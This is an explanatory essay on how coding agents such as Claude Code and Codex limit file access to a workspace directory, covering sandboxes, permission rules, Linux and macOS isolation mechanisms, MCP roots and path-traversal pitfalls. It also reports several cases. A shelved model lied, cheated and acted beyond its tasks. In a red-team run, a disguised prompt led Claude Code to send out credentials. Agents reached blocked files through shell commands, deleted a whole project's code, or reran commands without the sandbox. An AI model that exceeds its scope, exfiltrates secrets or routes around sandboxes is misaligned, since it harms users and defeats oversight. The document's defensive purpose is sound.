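# The workspace directory as the unit of authority for software agents

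## What does it mean to give a software agent a directory?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Both can run on the user's own computer, so their makers have had to decide which of the user's files an agent may touch. Usually, the user starts the agent in a directory, or folder, which becomes its workspace. The agent can work freely on anything in the workspace, including subdirectories, but it needs approval to make changes outside it, or cannot make them at all.

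The arrangement is convenient, but it is harder to say whether the actions that count as "inside the directory" are roughly the ones an agent should be free to take. Understanding why anyone would doubt this requires a little knowledge of agents and file systems.

### A failing test

Suppose a developer runs a web shop whose server code is in a directory called `server`. One of the code's automatic tests, which checks that a discount code lowers the total, has begun to fail. The developer opens a terminal, moves to `server`, starts an agent there and types "fix the failing test".

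A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. An ordinary program called the harness offers the model a set of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) and runs the ones the model picks. In Anthropic's words, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the details, such as "run a command" and the command that starts the tests. The harness checks the call against its rules, may ask the developer for approval, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces the next call.

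For this request, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. This is a short session. Long ones run to hundreds of rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the damage coding agents do to files.

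Editing a file and running the tests are different kinds of step, though they look alike in that sequence. When the agent edits a file with the harness's editing tool, the harness makes the change itself and can check the file's name first. To run the tests, the harness starts another program, which opens whatever files its own code specifies. Only the command and the program's text output pass through the harness.

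### Names and rights

Files on a computer form a tree of directories, and a path is a route through the tree. An absolute path, such as `/home/dev/shop/server/src/cart.js`, starts at the root. A relative path, such as `src/cart.js`, leaves off the beginning, which the operating system fills in from the program's working directory. Every running program has a working directory and normally passes it on to the programs it starts. Our agent's working directory is `server`, so `src/cart.js` refers to the shop's cart code. In another project, the same relative path would refer to a different file or to no file.

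A working directory sets where relative paths start, but it doesn't limit which files a program can open. A program working in `server` can still try to open the developer's login keys, stored elsewhere under `/home/dev`, by using their full path. The operating system then checks whether the file's permissions allow access to the account the program runs under. A program normally runs under the account of the person who started it. The developer started the harness and the harness started the test runner, so the test runner has the developer's rights over every file the developer owns, including tax returns.

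This is ambient authority: a program can use a resource by naming it, because of the account the program runs under, without anyone having handed it that resource. The request "open `src/cart.js` for reading" names a file and an operation but gives no evidence that this program should have this file for this job. (The main alternative is a capability-based system, in which a program can use only what someone has handed to it.) Anthropic states the consequence for agents bluntly: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

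A program's permission is what the rules let it do directly. Its authority is everything it can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on what it does. Suppose the rules let the agent write only in `server`, and it rewrites a test there. The next morning, the developer runs the tests by hand without restrictions, so the rewritten test runs with the developer's full rights. Although the agent had permission to change files only in `server`, its authority extended to anything the developer's account can do.

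### Three jobs for one directory

Vendors use the workspace for three jobs, and it is easy to mistake them for one.

Giving a software agent a directory determines what relative paths refer to, both in the commands the agent runs and in the rules that govern it. In Anthropic's rule syntax, for example, permission to read in the relative path `src` covers only the `src` in the current directory.

The directory also marks what the user trusts. A project can carry its own settings for the agent, including rules that approve actions in advance and scripts that run automatically, so a project copied from a stranger may bring the stranger's settings with it. In an interactive session, Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder, and doesn't apply the project's own allow rules until the user says yes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three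 reported vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had consented to anything. The fix each time was to wait until the user accepts before reading and running the project's configuration.

Finally, the workspace limits what the agent may change, which is the job people usually have in mind.

The three can apply to different directories in a single session. Suppose `server` is a git repository (a project whose history is recorded by the version-control program git), and a developer starts Claude Code in `server/checkout`. Relative names then start from `checkout`, and edits are limited to that directory by default. But Anthropic attaches trust to the root of the repository, so the developer has trusted all of `server`. Codex has a different mismatch. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` as well as the current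 directory, so the agent may write in a place the developer never chose.

None of this is a bug, because a developer can trust a colleague's code completely and still not want an agent to rewrite it, and a sensible product has to allow for that. But it means that "the agent has this directory" is three claims, and someone who has agreed to one may not have thought about the others.

### Why vendors settled on it

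The obvious alternative is for the agent to ask permission for every action. Claude Code initially worked much like this. It could read freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests, and that approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop examining them, appeared within weeks.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove inattention, because most of what an agent does while repairing a test is harmless, and an alert user might approve just as much of it. The bigger problem is that a request shows so little. In the web shop, the developer would see the command `npm test`, a description such as "Run the test suite", and a choice of answers, but no list of the files the tests will touch. Zhong and colleagues imagine a project that depends on a malicious third-party component. The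 agent proposes a build command that looks innocuous, and even a careful user would approve it. During the build, the component's script reads the user's login key and changes the configuration of the user's command line.

Limiting an agent to its workspace replaces most of these questions with a single decision at the start. Anthropic added a sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system enforces on a process and on every process it starts, and let the agent run largely without interruption inside it. Requests for approval fell by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure accidents. Anthropic has also tried replacing the tired human with a second model that reviews actions, but by its own account this reviewer misses about 17% of the actions that overstep the task, which is a reason to keep a fixed boundary as well.

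The boundary can also be stated in one sentence. According to Anthropic, in the mode that asks for approvals, Claude Code can write only in the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, unless the user explicitly allows more. Anyone who knows this rule can predict whether an edit will go through without knowing anything about the task. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that users no longer have to rely on the agent's intentions alone, because the limits hold whatever the agent intends.

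There is some reason not to rely on a model's intentions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after those tests. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the model had tried to act beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. Harm can also occur when the model is not at fault. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that read like routine work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft,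 such as a block on the outgoing connection or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach. A boundary that restricted only writing would not have protected the credentials, because Claude Code only had to read them.

The operating system can also enforce a directory boundary. The harness can apply rules to its own editing tool, but the test runner does not go through that tool. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 77 of them a cause was that shell commands fell outside the rules on built-in tools. Screening the text of commands does not fix this, because many different commands can delete the same file. A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system handles every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it, and can refuse based on the file's location. The system has no record of which files relate to a discount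 code, so it could not enforce a rule written in those terms.

A final advantage is that the directory often coincides with a version-controlled project, where the user can see what changed and undo it. When OpenAI's Codex launches, it checks whether the folder is under version control, and recommends write access if it is and read-only access if it is not. However, among the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, users recovered easily in 31%, for example by restoring files from git, and could not fully recover in 40%. Some of the lost work had not yet been committed, that is, saved in the project's history.

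### Five tests for a scope

A directory is convenient because the user can remember it and the operating system can check it, but neither fact makes it the right boundary for a task. A coherent scope for an agent should pass five tests.

1. Is the line well defined? For any file at any moment, there should be one answer to whether it lies inside. A tree of directories seems to guarantee this, provided that a path always leads where it appears to lead.

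2. Can anything enforce it? A rule that binds the harness and leaves the test runner free is closer to a request. The rule also has to survive the user. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the six major harnesses they compared either leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on, or offer to rerun a blocked command without it, in which case the line is about as firm as the attention of the person clicking.

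3. Does it fit the work? The scope should contain what the task needs and not much more. Programs read settings from the user's home directory, and package managers write to shared directories far from any project. In 41 of the 290 reports the sandbox was a poor match for the job, in some cases because it blocked test suites or builds. People who meet that often enough turn it off.

4. Does it separate harmful acts from harmless ones? Two of the reports make a telling pair. One user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the entire home directory. Another asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A directory boundary on reading stops the first agent and is no use against the second. Of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project. People publish their disasters and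 not their uneventful afternoons, so this is no estimate of how often agents stray, but it does suggest that a good deal of the harm happens on each side of the line.

5. Do the effects of acts inside it stay inside? This is the gap between permission and authority again. The rewritten test never left `server`, and every write the agent made was one the rules allowed. The effects got out when the developer ran it.

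## What do current coding agents allow inside and outside the directory?

Suppose the agent repairing the discount test in `server` tries to read a price list one level up, in `shop`. Whether it can read that file, and whether it can change it, depends on the product, the mode the user has chosen, and whether the agent uses the harness's file tool or a shell command.

The table below starts from a 2026 paper by Zhong and colleagues that compares the defaults of six major harnesses. The Claude Code row follows documentation that Anthropic published between August and October 2026, and the Codex row adds details from OpenAI's current documentation. The rows for Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent), Cursor (a code editor built around an agent), Copilot (the agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code) and OpenCode (an open-source agent) rely only on the paper. The paper's reports of misuse end in March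 2026, so those four rows probably describe the products in the first half of that year.

| Agent | Inside the project | Outside the project | Sandbox on by default? | When a command fails in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads freely, asks before writing | File tools ask before reading or writing; sandboxed commands can read most files but not write | No | The agent may retry without the sandbox; the permission mode settles who approves |
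| Codex | Reads and writes freely | File tools ask before reading; writing needs approval; sandboxed commands can read | Yes | Asks the user whether to rerun it without the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Reads freely, asks before writing | Refuses | No | No fallback listed |
| Cursor | Reads and writes freely | Reads and writes freely | Yes | Asks the user whether to rerun it without the sandbox |
| Copilot | Reads freely, asks before writing | Refuses | No | No fallback listed |
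| OpenCode | Reads and writes freely | Asks | It has none | Does not arise |

Where a cell in the two middle columns doesn't mention commands, it describes the harness's file tools only.

The Claude Code row describes Manual mode, which Anthropic calls `default` in configuration files. Despite that name, the mode a session starts in depends on the user's plan and settings and on where they launch it. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code's file tools read outside the workspace without prompting the user.

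### Three layers of control

In the table, Gemini CLI and Copilot look strictest and Cursor least strict. That ranking applies only to file tools, and a harness can also impose rules in two other places.

A harness can have rules for whether to allow a call to its own file tools, refuse it or ask the user. Claude Code and OpenCode let users write these rules for particular paths and tools, while Gemini CLI supports them only for whole tools. Cursor lets users list files that its tools should not access, a feature Zhong and colleagues label "best-effort".

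Those rules miss shell commands, so most harnesses also compare the text of each command with a list of patterns. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 built-in rules in Copilot, spread over 5,600 lines of code, and 120 in Codex, against ten in OpenCode and none in Cursor. A pattern can match `npm test`, but what that command does depends on the project's scripts, which the agent may have just edited. Filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect were a cause in 52 of the 290 reports of misuse.

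The sandbox restricts any process a command starts, but in Claude Code it covers only shell commands. The harness and its file tools run outside it. If the developer configures the sandbox to deny reads of a folder, shell commands can't read the folder, but the Read tool still can.

Claude Code's permission rules carry over to the sandbox better than the sandbox's rules carry over to the built-in tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code merges the paths in the user's permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a rule that denies a file to the Read tool also binds sandboxed commands. The sandbox is off by default, and without it the rule does not carry over to shell commands. Zhong and colleagues cite five reports in which an agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool read it with a shell command. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns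 that the most common mistake is to assume the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Cursor's sandbox confines commands by default, but its file tools can access files anywhere. Gemini CLI confines its file tools to the project but runs commands without a sandbox unless the user sets one up. Codex treats file tools and commands more alike, because OpenAI applies one sandbox to both built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts.

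Claude Code also starts helper programs outside its sandbox, including hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points), local tool servers, and the command that fills in the status line. They run with the user's full access. To put them behind the same boundary as the sandboxed commands, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

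### Fewer prompts, and a way out

When users turn on Claude Code's sandbox, they choose between two modes with identical limits. In one, sandboxed commands run without approval, while the other keeps the usual approval requests. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84%, but only the first mode could produce a drop that large.

That mode also changes what the agent may do inside the project. In Manual mode, the file-editing tool prompts the user before each edit. With the sandbox on and commands approved automatically, a shell command can make the same edit without a prompt. So a user who turns on the sandbox for safety gets tighter limits outside the project but less supervision inside it. Few users would guess this from the word "sandbox", though it may well be a good trade, since people approved nearly all the requests anyway.

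The sandbox also creates ongoing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because the sandbox has to be configured for each new thing the agent needs. Docker, which runs software in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does a file-watching program used by the test runner Jest.

When a command needs something the sandbox forbids, it fails. Zhong and colleagues point out that the Linux mechanisms in these products apply whatever policy is already in place and cannot hold an unexpected request open for a decision, so the harness cannot pause the command to ask about a single file. It detects the problem only when the command fails, and the usual remedy is to rerun the command with no sandbox, even if it needed only one more directory.

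Who approves that second run in Claude Code depends on the mode. In Manual mode the user sees a request labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode the reviewing model decides, and in the mode that skips permission checks the retry runs without approval. A fourth mode refuses it. If the user has written a rule approving a certain command, such as a build command, the rule also approves the unsandboxed retry, which runs with the user's full access. Anthropic provides a strict setting that removes the retry, and organisations can impose that setting.

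By default, Codex asks the user to approve actions that its sandbox doesn't permit. When Zhong and colleagues told it to replace one word in a file a level above the project, the approval request displayed a generated shell script of several lines, with an option never to ask again about that kind of in-place editing command. That option would have permitted a whole class of edits, when the user wanted to permit only one edit to one file. OpenAI also lets users hand these requests to a reviewing agent. The agent doesn't review actions the sandbox already permits, so the directory boundary also determines which actions it checks.

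The table's "no fallback listed" entries are weak evidence that an agent has no fallback. Zhong and colleagues list Claude Code's sandbox only as opt-in, as they do for Gemini CLI and Copilot, but Claude Code does have a fallback.

### How the operating system holds the line

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both run the agent's commands through a program called bubblewrap. A Linux process accesses files through a table of mounts, which determines what appears at each path, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) can give a process a private version of that table. Bubblewrap sets up a private table for the command. It mounts the whole file tree as read-only, then the workspace on top as writable, then any protected paths on top of that as read-only again. If the test runner tries to change a file in the developer's home directory, it gets a read-only file system error, even though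 the developer's account owns the file. Programs outside the sandbox still use the ordinary, writable tree.

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts what a process can do with files without changing its view of them. A program lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing and deleting, adds exceptions of the form "writing is allowed in this directory and everything below it", and applies the resulting policy to itself. A process can add restrictions later but can never remove one, so loosening the policy means starting again.

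Landlock rules can only add rights. Once one rule allows writing throughout `server`, another cannot make `server/.git` read-only, so Landlock is a poor fit for a workspace that contains read-only paths. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's mechanism, but OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists bubblewrap as the main one on Linux, together with seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. Codex falls back to Landlock on computers where bubblewrap cannot work. It will not run under a policy that the available mechanism cannot enforce.

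macOS has a sandboxing framework called Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile that specifies which operations to allow on which paths, and the kernel checks each operation against the profile at runtime. Codex launches each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode.

Anthropic's sandbox program blocks changes to certain sensitive files, but it protects more of them on macOS, where it checks each write as it happens, than on Linux, where it prepares a view beforehand. On macOS, the rule applies to matching files in any repository that appears in the project during the session. On Linux, the program lists the files to protect once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top of the project and includes copies found a little way into subdirectories, but it misses anything created later in the session. If the agent in `server` downloads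 another repository into a subdirectory, that repository's sensitive files are read-only on macOS and writable on Linux. The scope should determine whether a file is writable at any moment, but here that also depends on the developer's operating system.

Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing or the system is unsupported, unless the user or an administrator has set it to stop instead. On Windows, its sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. Codex has a native Windows sandbox in a stronger and a weaker version, and the weaker one cannot enforce some of the rules that make parts of a directory read-only.

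### Most reads stay open

These sandboxes generally let commands write only to the workspace and sometimes a temporary directory, but they let commands read files outside those locations.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Anthropic says this includes credential files, and it provides no built-in list of credentials to block. An agent that used a sandboxed shell command to search the user's whole home directory for one project file would not break any default rule.

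According to OpenAI, Codex's commands by default cannot use the network and can write only in the workspace. For users who also want to limit reading, OpenAI gives a separate recipe that blocks access to the whole disk and then allows a minimal set of system folders. The need for these exceptions suggests that reading stays open by default because an agent has to run compilers and other tools stored outside the project, which in turn read libraries and settings from other places.

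Vendors have not always been clear about whether agents can read files outside the directory. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, describes file isolation as ensuring that Claude can "only access or modify specific directories", but its fuller account of the mechanism mentions only blocking changes to files elsewhere.

The best argument for open reads is that a program can't send a secret anywhere without a network connection. Both vendors block network access by default. Claude Code's sandboxed commands must go through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites, and that list starts empty. But protection weakens as the user approves more sites. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can allow data theft, and says effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits. Even with a sandbox,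 whatever the agent reads goes to the company running the model, whether Anthropic or another provider. Users may not have meant to share tax returns or a client's records with that company.

Users can close most of the gap. One Claude Code setting blocks sandboxed commands from accessing the home directory and other places that hold personal files, but leaves the workspace readable. It also makes the harness prompt the user before running recognised file-reading commands outside the workspace, even in the mode that otherwise skips permission checks. Another setting masks a credential. On Linux, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password or key only in requests to approved sites, so the test runner can log in to a service without holding the key. On a Mac, masking a credential file only blocks access to it.

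Anthropic made a different choice for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The code can access nothing on the real computer except the folder the user selected and a settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic reasoned that Cowork's users often cannot judge a shell command, so a boundary that relied on them to approve exceptions would not protect them. Anthropic gives developers the looser boundary because it expects them to understand what they approve.

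### Read-only places inside the workspace

Both vendors stop sandboxed commands from changing certain files even inside the workspace, mainly because the harness or another program will later act on their contents.

Codex protects `.git`, where git keeps a project's history and settings, and two agent configuration folders, `.codex` and `.agents`. These paths and everything beneath them are read-only. In some projects, `.git` is a file pointing to a directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too.

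Claude Code's list is longer. It covers:

- the project's Claude settings, hooks, custom commands and tool-server configuration, both in the workspace and in the directories above it;
- files that a shell reads when it starts, the settings folders of two families of code editor, and the hooks and configuration inside `.git`;
- files that would make git treat the workspace itself as a repository's internal storage;
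- most of the user's personal Claude folder, which matters if a user has made that folder writable.

Codex and Claude Code treat the `.git` directory differently. Codex blocks writes to it by default, and committing requires such writes, so an agent has to go outside the sandbox to commit its work. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can cause programs to run, so the agent can commit freely. Codex's rule better protects the project's history from a careless command, but it interrupts an ordinary step in programming.

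Claude Code's protection also interrupts people. If switching to another version of a project requires replacing a protected file, git fails, and the agent may offer to rerun the command without the sandbox. No rule can exempt a single protected path, but the user can approve the unsandboxed retry, run git by hand, or turn off file isolation for every path.

The sandbox enforces these protections. Claude Code's permission system has a separate list of protected paths for its file tools, and the rule for those paths depends on the mode. In the mode that skips permission checks, the file tools can write even to protected paths. The sandbox can therefore block a shell command from writing to a settings file that the editing tool can change in the same session.

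### Codex's permission profiles

A single directory boundary cannot express "edit the code, read the documentation, and leave the passwords alone". OpenAI's Codex has a more detailed system, called permission profiles, which was still in beta in July 2026. Each profile is a named set of file and network rules. Of the three built-in profiles, one allows only reading, one allows writing in the workspace and temporary directories, and one removes all restrictions.

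Users can also write their own profiles. Each file rule assigns a path one of three values: `read`, `write` (which includes reading) or `deny`. The rule for the more specific path wins, and if two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. For the web shop, the developer could make `server` writable, set `server/docs` to `read`, and deny every file whose name ends in `.env`, where projects often keep passwords. A profile can also deny the user's documents folder but allow writing in one of its subfolders.

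This system keeps the workspace as a label, `:workspace_roots`, to which the user attaches rules. The label can stand for several directories, and the same rules then apply inside each. This suits real work better than one writable folder, since a task seldom needs every file in a project equally. It also loses some of the simplicity that made the directory appealing. To predict whether an edit will be allowed, the developer now has to know the profile, any profile it extends, and which rules take precedence.

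Profiles do not combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains one of the older settings, Codex normally uses the older system and ignores the profile. On Linux and Windows, a rule such as "deny every `.env` file" may require Codex to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. The user may have to set how many levels down it looks, and an `.env` file below that depth would stay readable.

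Profiles govern only the commands that Codex runs locally in its sandbox. Browser control, connected apps and external tool servers have their own controls.

### "Roots" in the Model Context Protocol

In Claude Code too, the directory boundary does not cover tool servers, although many of them work with the user's files. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as database search or document conversion. Most agents connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. A server that runs on the developer's computer usually has the developer's access rights.

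Under the Model Context Protocol, a client could tell a server about the workspace by supplying a list of "roots", each the address of a directory or file, such as the web shop's `server` directory. The protocol's June 2025 specification stated that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem". A reader could easily have taken this for an access rule.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says that servers "should" respect root boundaries, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. An undated guide from the Model Context Protocol explains that the wording is "should" because clients cannot control the code a server runs, and so could not check that a server enforced the boundary. The guide recommends roots for preventing accidents with servers the user already trusts, and leaves real security to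 file permissions and sandboxes.

In the specification of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol does not keep servers within them. As before, servers "should" respect these boundaries. The revision corrected the description of the boundaries, which the protocol had never enforced.

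The same version deprecates roots, so they still work but new software should not adopt them. Model Context Protocol (2026) promises at least twelve more months of support, and *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the first version released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove them.

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal known as SEP-2577, gives three reasons for retiring roots. Few clients offered them and few servers relied on them. Their meaning was vague, since a server was free to ignore them. And there were more explicit ways to tell a server where to work. Van Gent also sees a modest gain in security, because a list of roots reveals something about the user's files, which a malicious server could use to try to reach other files.

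The proposal's main purpose is to keep the standard small, and it also retires two unrelated features, so it should not be read as a judgment on directories as boundaries. The complaint about vagueness is still relevant, because server authors had little reason to build on a boundary that nobody had to respect, and users had little reason to trust it.

The maintainers recommend three replacements. The client can name the directory or file in each tool call, so that a request to convert a document includes that document's path. The client can also use resource addresses, which a server assigns to the items it offers. Finally, whoever installs the server can list its directories in the server's configuration. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the change because it puts the scope of access "back to where it belongs", and says that one such place is a policy layer the operator controls.

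Naming a file in each call fits a task more closely than announcing a whole project in advance, but it restricts the server no more than roots did. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, a guide for programmers, says that a server given roots still accesses files with its own permissions. A server given a path does too, so it can open the document it was asked to convert and then open another in the same directory. To prevent that, the user has to limit the server's process. Anthropic's sandbox program can do this for a single tool server, using the same operating-system mechanisms that confine Claude Code's commands.

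## Can a path be trusted to stay inside the directory?

A computer has to apply the rule "write only in `server`" through names. On Linux and macOS, a directory is a list of entries, each pairing a name with a file or another directory. To open `server/src/cart.js`, the operating system looks up each name in turn until it reaches the file. Programmers call this resolving the path. So "this file is inside `server`" means that a path starting at `server` leads to the file.

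Four ordinary features of file systems (parent references, symbolic links, hard links and mounts) can give a file several paths or make a path lead somewhere its spelling doesn't suggest.

### What "inside" could mean

The name `..` refers to a directory's parent, so a path that begins with `server` can still lead outside it. Projects often use such paths, for instance when a test loads a file from a neighbouring directory. One possible check is to remove each `..` along with the name before it and see whether the path still begins with `server`, but this works only if the name before each `..` belongs to an ordinary directory.

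A path inside the directory may belong to a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that redirects whoever opens it to another path. Suppose `server/shared` is a link to `common`, a neighbouring directory of price rules that several parts of the web shop use. If the agent deletes the link, only `server` changes, but if it edits a file through the link, it changes `common` and affects everything else that uses those rules.

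The link also means that cancelling `..` against the name before it can give the wrong directory. Linux resolves `server/shared/..` to `shop`, because it follows the link to `common` before going up, whereas cancelling the names would give `server`. Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that Unix systems follow a link before applying the `..` after it, while Windows cancels the two names even if the first doesn't exist. The same path can therefore lead to different files on two computers that hold the same project.

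A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the original. If `server/prices.csv` has a hard link in the developer's accounts folder, the file is as much outside `server` as inside it. Resolving the path won't reveal this, because a hard link doesn't redirect to another path. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking one stored copy of a component into many projects. An agent that edits the component in one project will also change it in the others if the editing program overwrites the existing file, but not if the program writes a new file and swaps it in.

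A mount attaches a file tree, such as a network drive, at a directory. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place. A path through a mount can lead to another machine without containing a symbolic link or `..`. The user may still regard those files as inside the project because they put them there on purpose.

"Inside" could describe how a path is spelled, where it leads, or whether the file belongs only to this project. A program can check the spelling easily and the destination with some effort, but the file system doesn't record which project a file belongs to.

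### Dot-dot in Plan 9

This problem long predates coding agents. In *Lexical File Names in Plan 9 or Getting Dot-Dot Right*, Pike (2000) blamed symbolic links for turning the Unix file tree into a graph, in which a directory can have several paths and `..` has no single obvious meaning.

In Pike's example, the home directories `rob` and `ken` appear side by side in `/home`, but both entries are links to directories on different disks. A user who goes to `ken` and then asks for `../rob` gets an error, because the parent of the real `ken` directory contains no `rob`. The Korn shell, a popular command-line program, hid the problem by keeping its own record of the names the user had typed, so `../rob` worked when changing directory in the shell but still failed in programs that relied on the operating system to resolve it. Pike called this "a symptom of a diseased system, not a healthy shell".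 A coding agent can have the same trouble if its harness resolves paths by processing their text and its test runner lets the operating system resolve them.

Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, has no symbolic links, but its mounts and binds (a bind makes one file or directory appear under another's name) caused the same ambiguity. Pike defined the parent of a directory as whatever a program would reach by dropping the last name from the directory's path. To implement this, the Plan 9 kernel stores with every open file the full name the program used to reach it. When a program looks up the parent of a directory that has two possible parents, the kernel checks which one matches the stored name. Renaming a directory can make a stored name wrong, but Pike thought such errors minor, uncommon and easy to understand.

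The definition makes names consistent, but it doesn't determine which files are inside a workspace. Pike counts a name as accurate if it is the one the program used, so a file reached through `server` has an accurate name in `server` no matter where its contents are stored.

That is less of a problem in Plan 9 than it would be in Unix. A bind lasts only while the system maintains it, and it applies only to the process that made it and perhaps some related ones. A symbolic link is part of the file system and affects every process that comes across it. Git records symbolic links but not hard links or mounts. A project copied from a stranger can therefore arrive with symbolic links in it, which helps explain why they dominate the public reports about agents.

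Pike urged the Unix community to try the same approach. When he repeated the suggestion on a mailing list in 2021, the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o replied that it could surely be done and that Linux already had several of the pieces. Linux still follows links before it applies `..`.

### Three ways to check a path badly

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Three of its entries describe most of the ways a program can fail to keep file access within a directory.

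MITRE's *CWE-22* describes path traversal, in which the way a path is written or resolved lets it reach a file outside the intended directory. This happens when a program builds a path from outside input and checks only the path's text. A check that a path begins with `server` will accept a neighbouring directory called `server-old`, and it will accept a path that starts in `server` and then leaves it through `..`. Deleting suspicious characters is also unreliable, because an operating system may accept several spellings of the same path, and the remaining characters can form a new forbidden pattern. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products.

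MITRE's *CWE-59*, link following, describes a program that checks a file name but fails to stop that name from leading through a link to an unintended file. Checking the link may not help, because it can lead to another link. In one of MITRE's examples, a container-management product accepted links to files in the same archive, but those files could themselves be links to places outside it. Another program checked for symbolic links but was vulnerable to a hard-link attack.

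The usual advice is to resolve the path, removing every `..` and symbolic link, and then check that the result is inside the directory. This catches most of the errors above, but it doesn't prevent the one described in MITRE's *CWE-367*, in which the path changes between the check and the use. After a program checks a path but before it opens the file, another process can replace part of the path with a link. Both steps look up the file by name, so they may reach different files. Shortening the interval between them makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem. MITRE's most basic advice is to leave out the check, which doesn't make the program safe but removes a false sense of security.

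Whether checking a path's text is enough depends on what else can change the files. Neil considers it sufficient when attackers have no access to the local file system. Coding agents break that condition by design, because the model that supplies the path for a file edit can also run commands in the workspace, and those commands can create links. Even without an attacker, a build that deletes and recreates a directory can change where a path leads.

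The interval between checking a path and using it can also be unusually long. An ordinary program may open a file microseconds after checking it, but a harness that asks for approval has to wait while a person reads the request. A test run may be rearranging the directory in the meantime.

### Resolving the path and opening the file together

The remedy is to check a path and open the file in a single operation that starts from a directory handle. A directory handle is a reference to an already opened directory, which a program can hold and pass on. The harness would open `server` once, when the session starts, and open every later file relative to that handle. If someone then renames `server` and puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original directory.

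A directory handle fixes only where a path starts. Unix has long had a call, `openat`, that opens a file relative to a directory handle, but according to a proposal for the Go programming language, it accepts absolute paths and follows `..` and links out of the directory. The program needs an additional rule that limits where the path may go.

Linux gained such rules in version 5.6 with a call named `openat2`. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, a program supplies a directory handle, a path and restrictions on how the kernel resolves the path. Under the "beneath" restriction, the kernel refuses the request if any step of the path leaves the directory, even if a later step returns to it. It also refuses to follow any link written as an absolute path, even one that leads back into the directory. If the request succeeds, the program receives a handle to the file the kernel reached. It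 can read and write through that handle without looking up the path again, so later changes to the path don't affect which file it uses.

Other processes may be moving directories while the kernel is resolving the path. If the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the directory, it returns an error, and the program can try again.

A second restriction, "in root", treats the directory as the top of the file system. An absolute link then starts from that directory, and `..` at the top stays there. This suits a container, which has its own complete file tree, but it could be confusing in a project on the developer's real disk. If `server/shared` used an absolute path to reach `common`, Linux would look for that full path underneath `server` and probably find nothing. Under the "beneath" rule, Linux would at least report that the link leads outside.

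Neither rule stops a path from crossing a mount. A program can also forbid crossing mounts or following symbolic links, but the manual warns against using either restriction indiscriminately. Symbolic links and bind mounts are common on ordinary computers, and a system update can introduce one into a path that previously worked.

Even kernel developers have made mistakes here. FreeBSD, a relative of Unix, had a "beneath" rule before Linux did, but a bug made it effectively insecure. Linux copied the idea without the bug, and FreeBSD later replaced its version with one based on Linux's.

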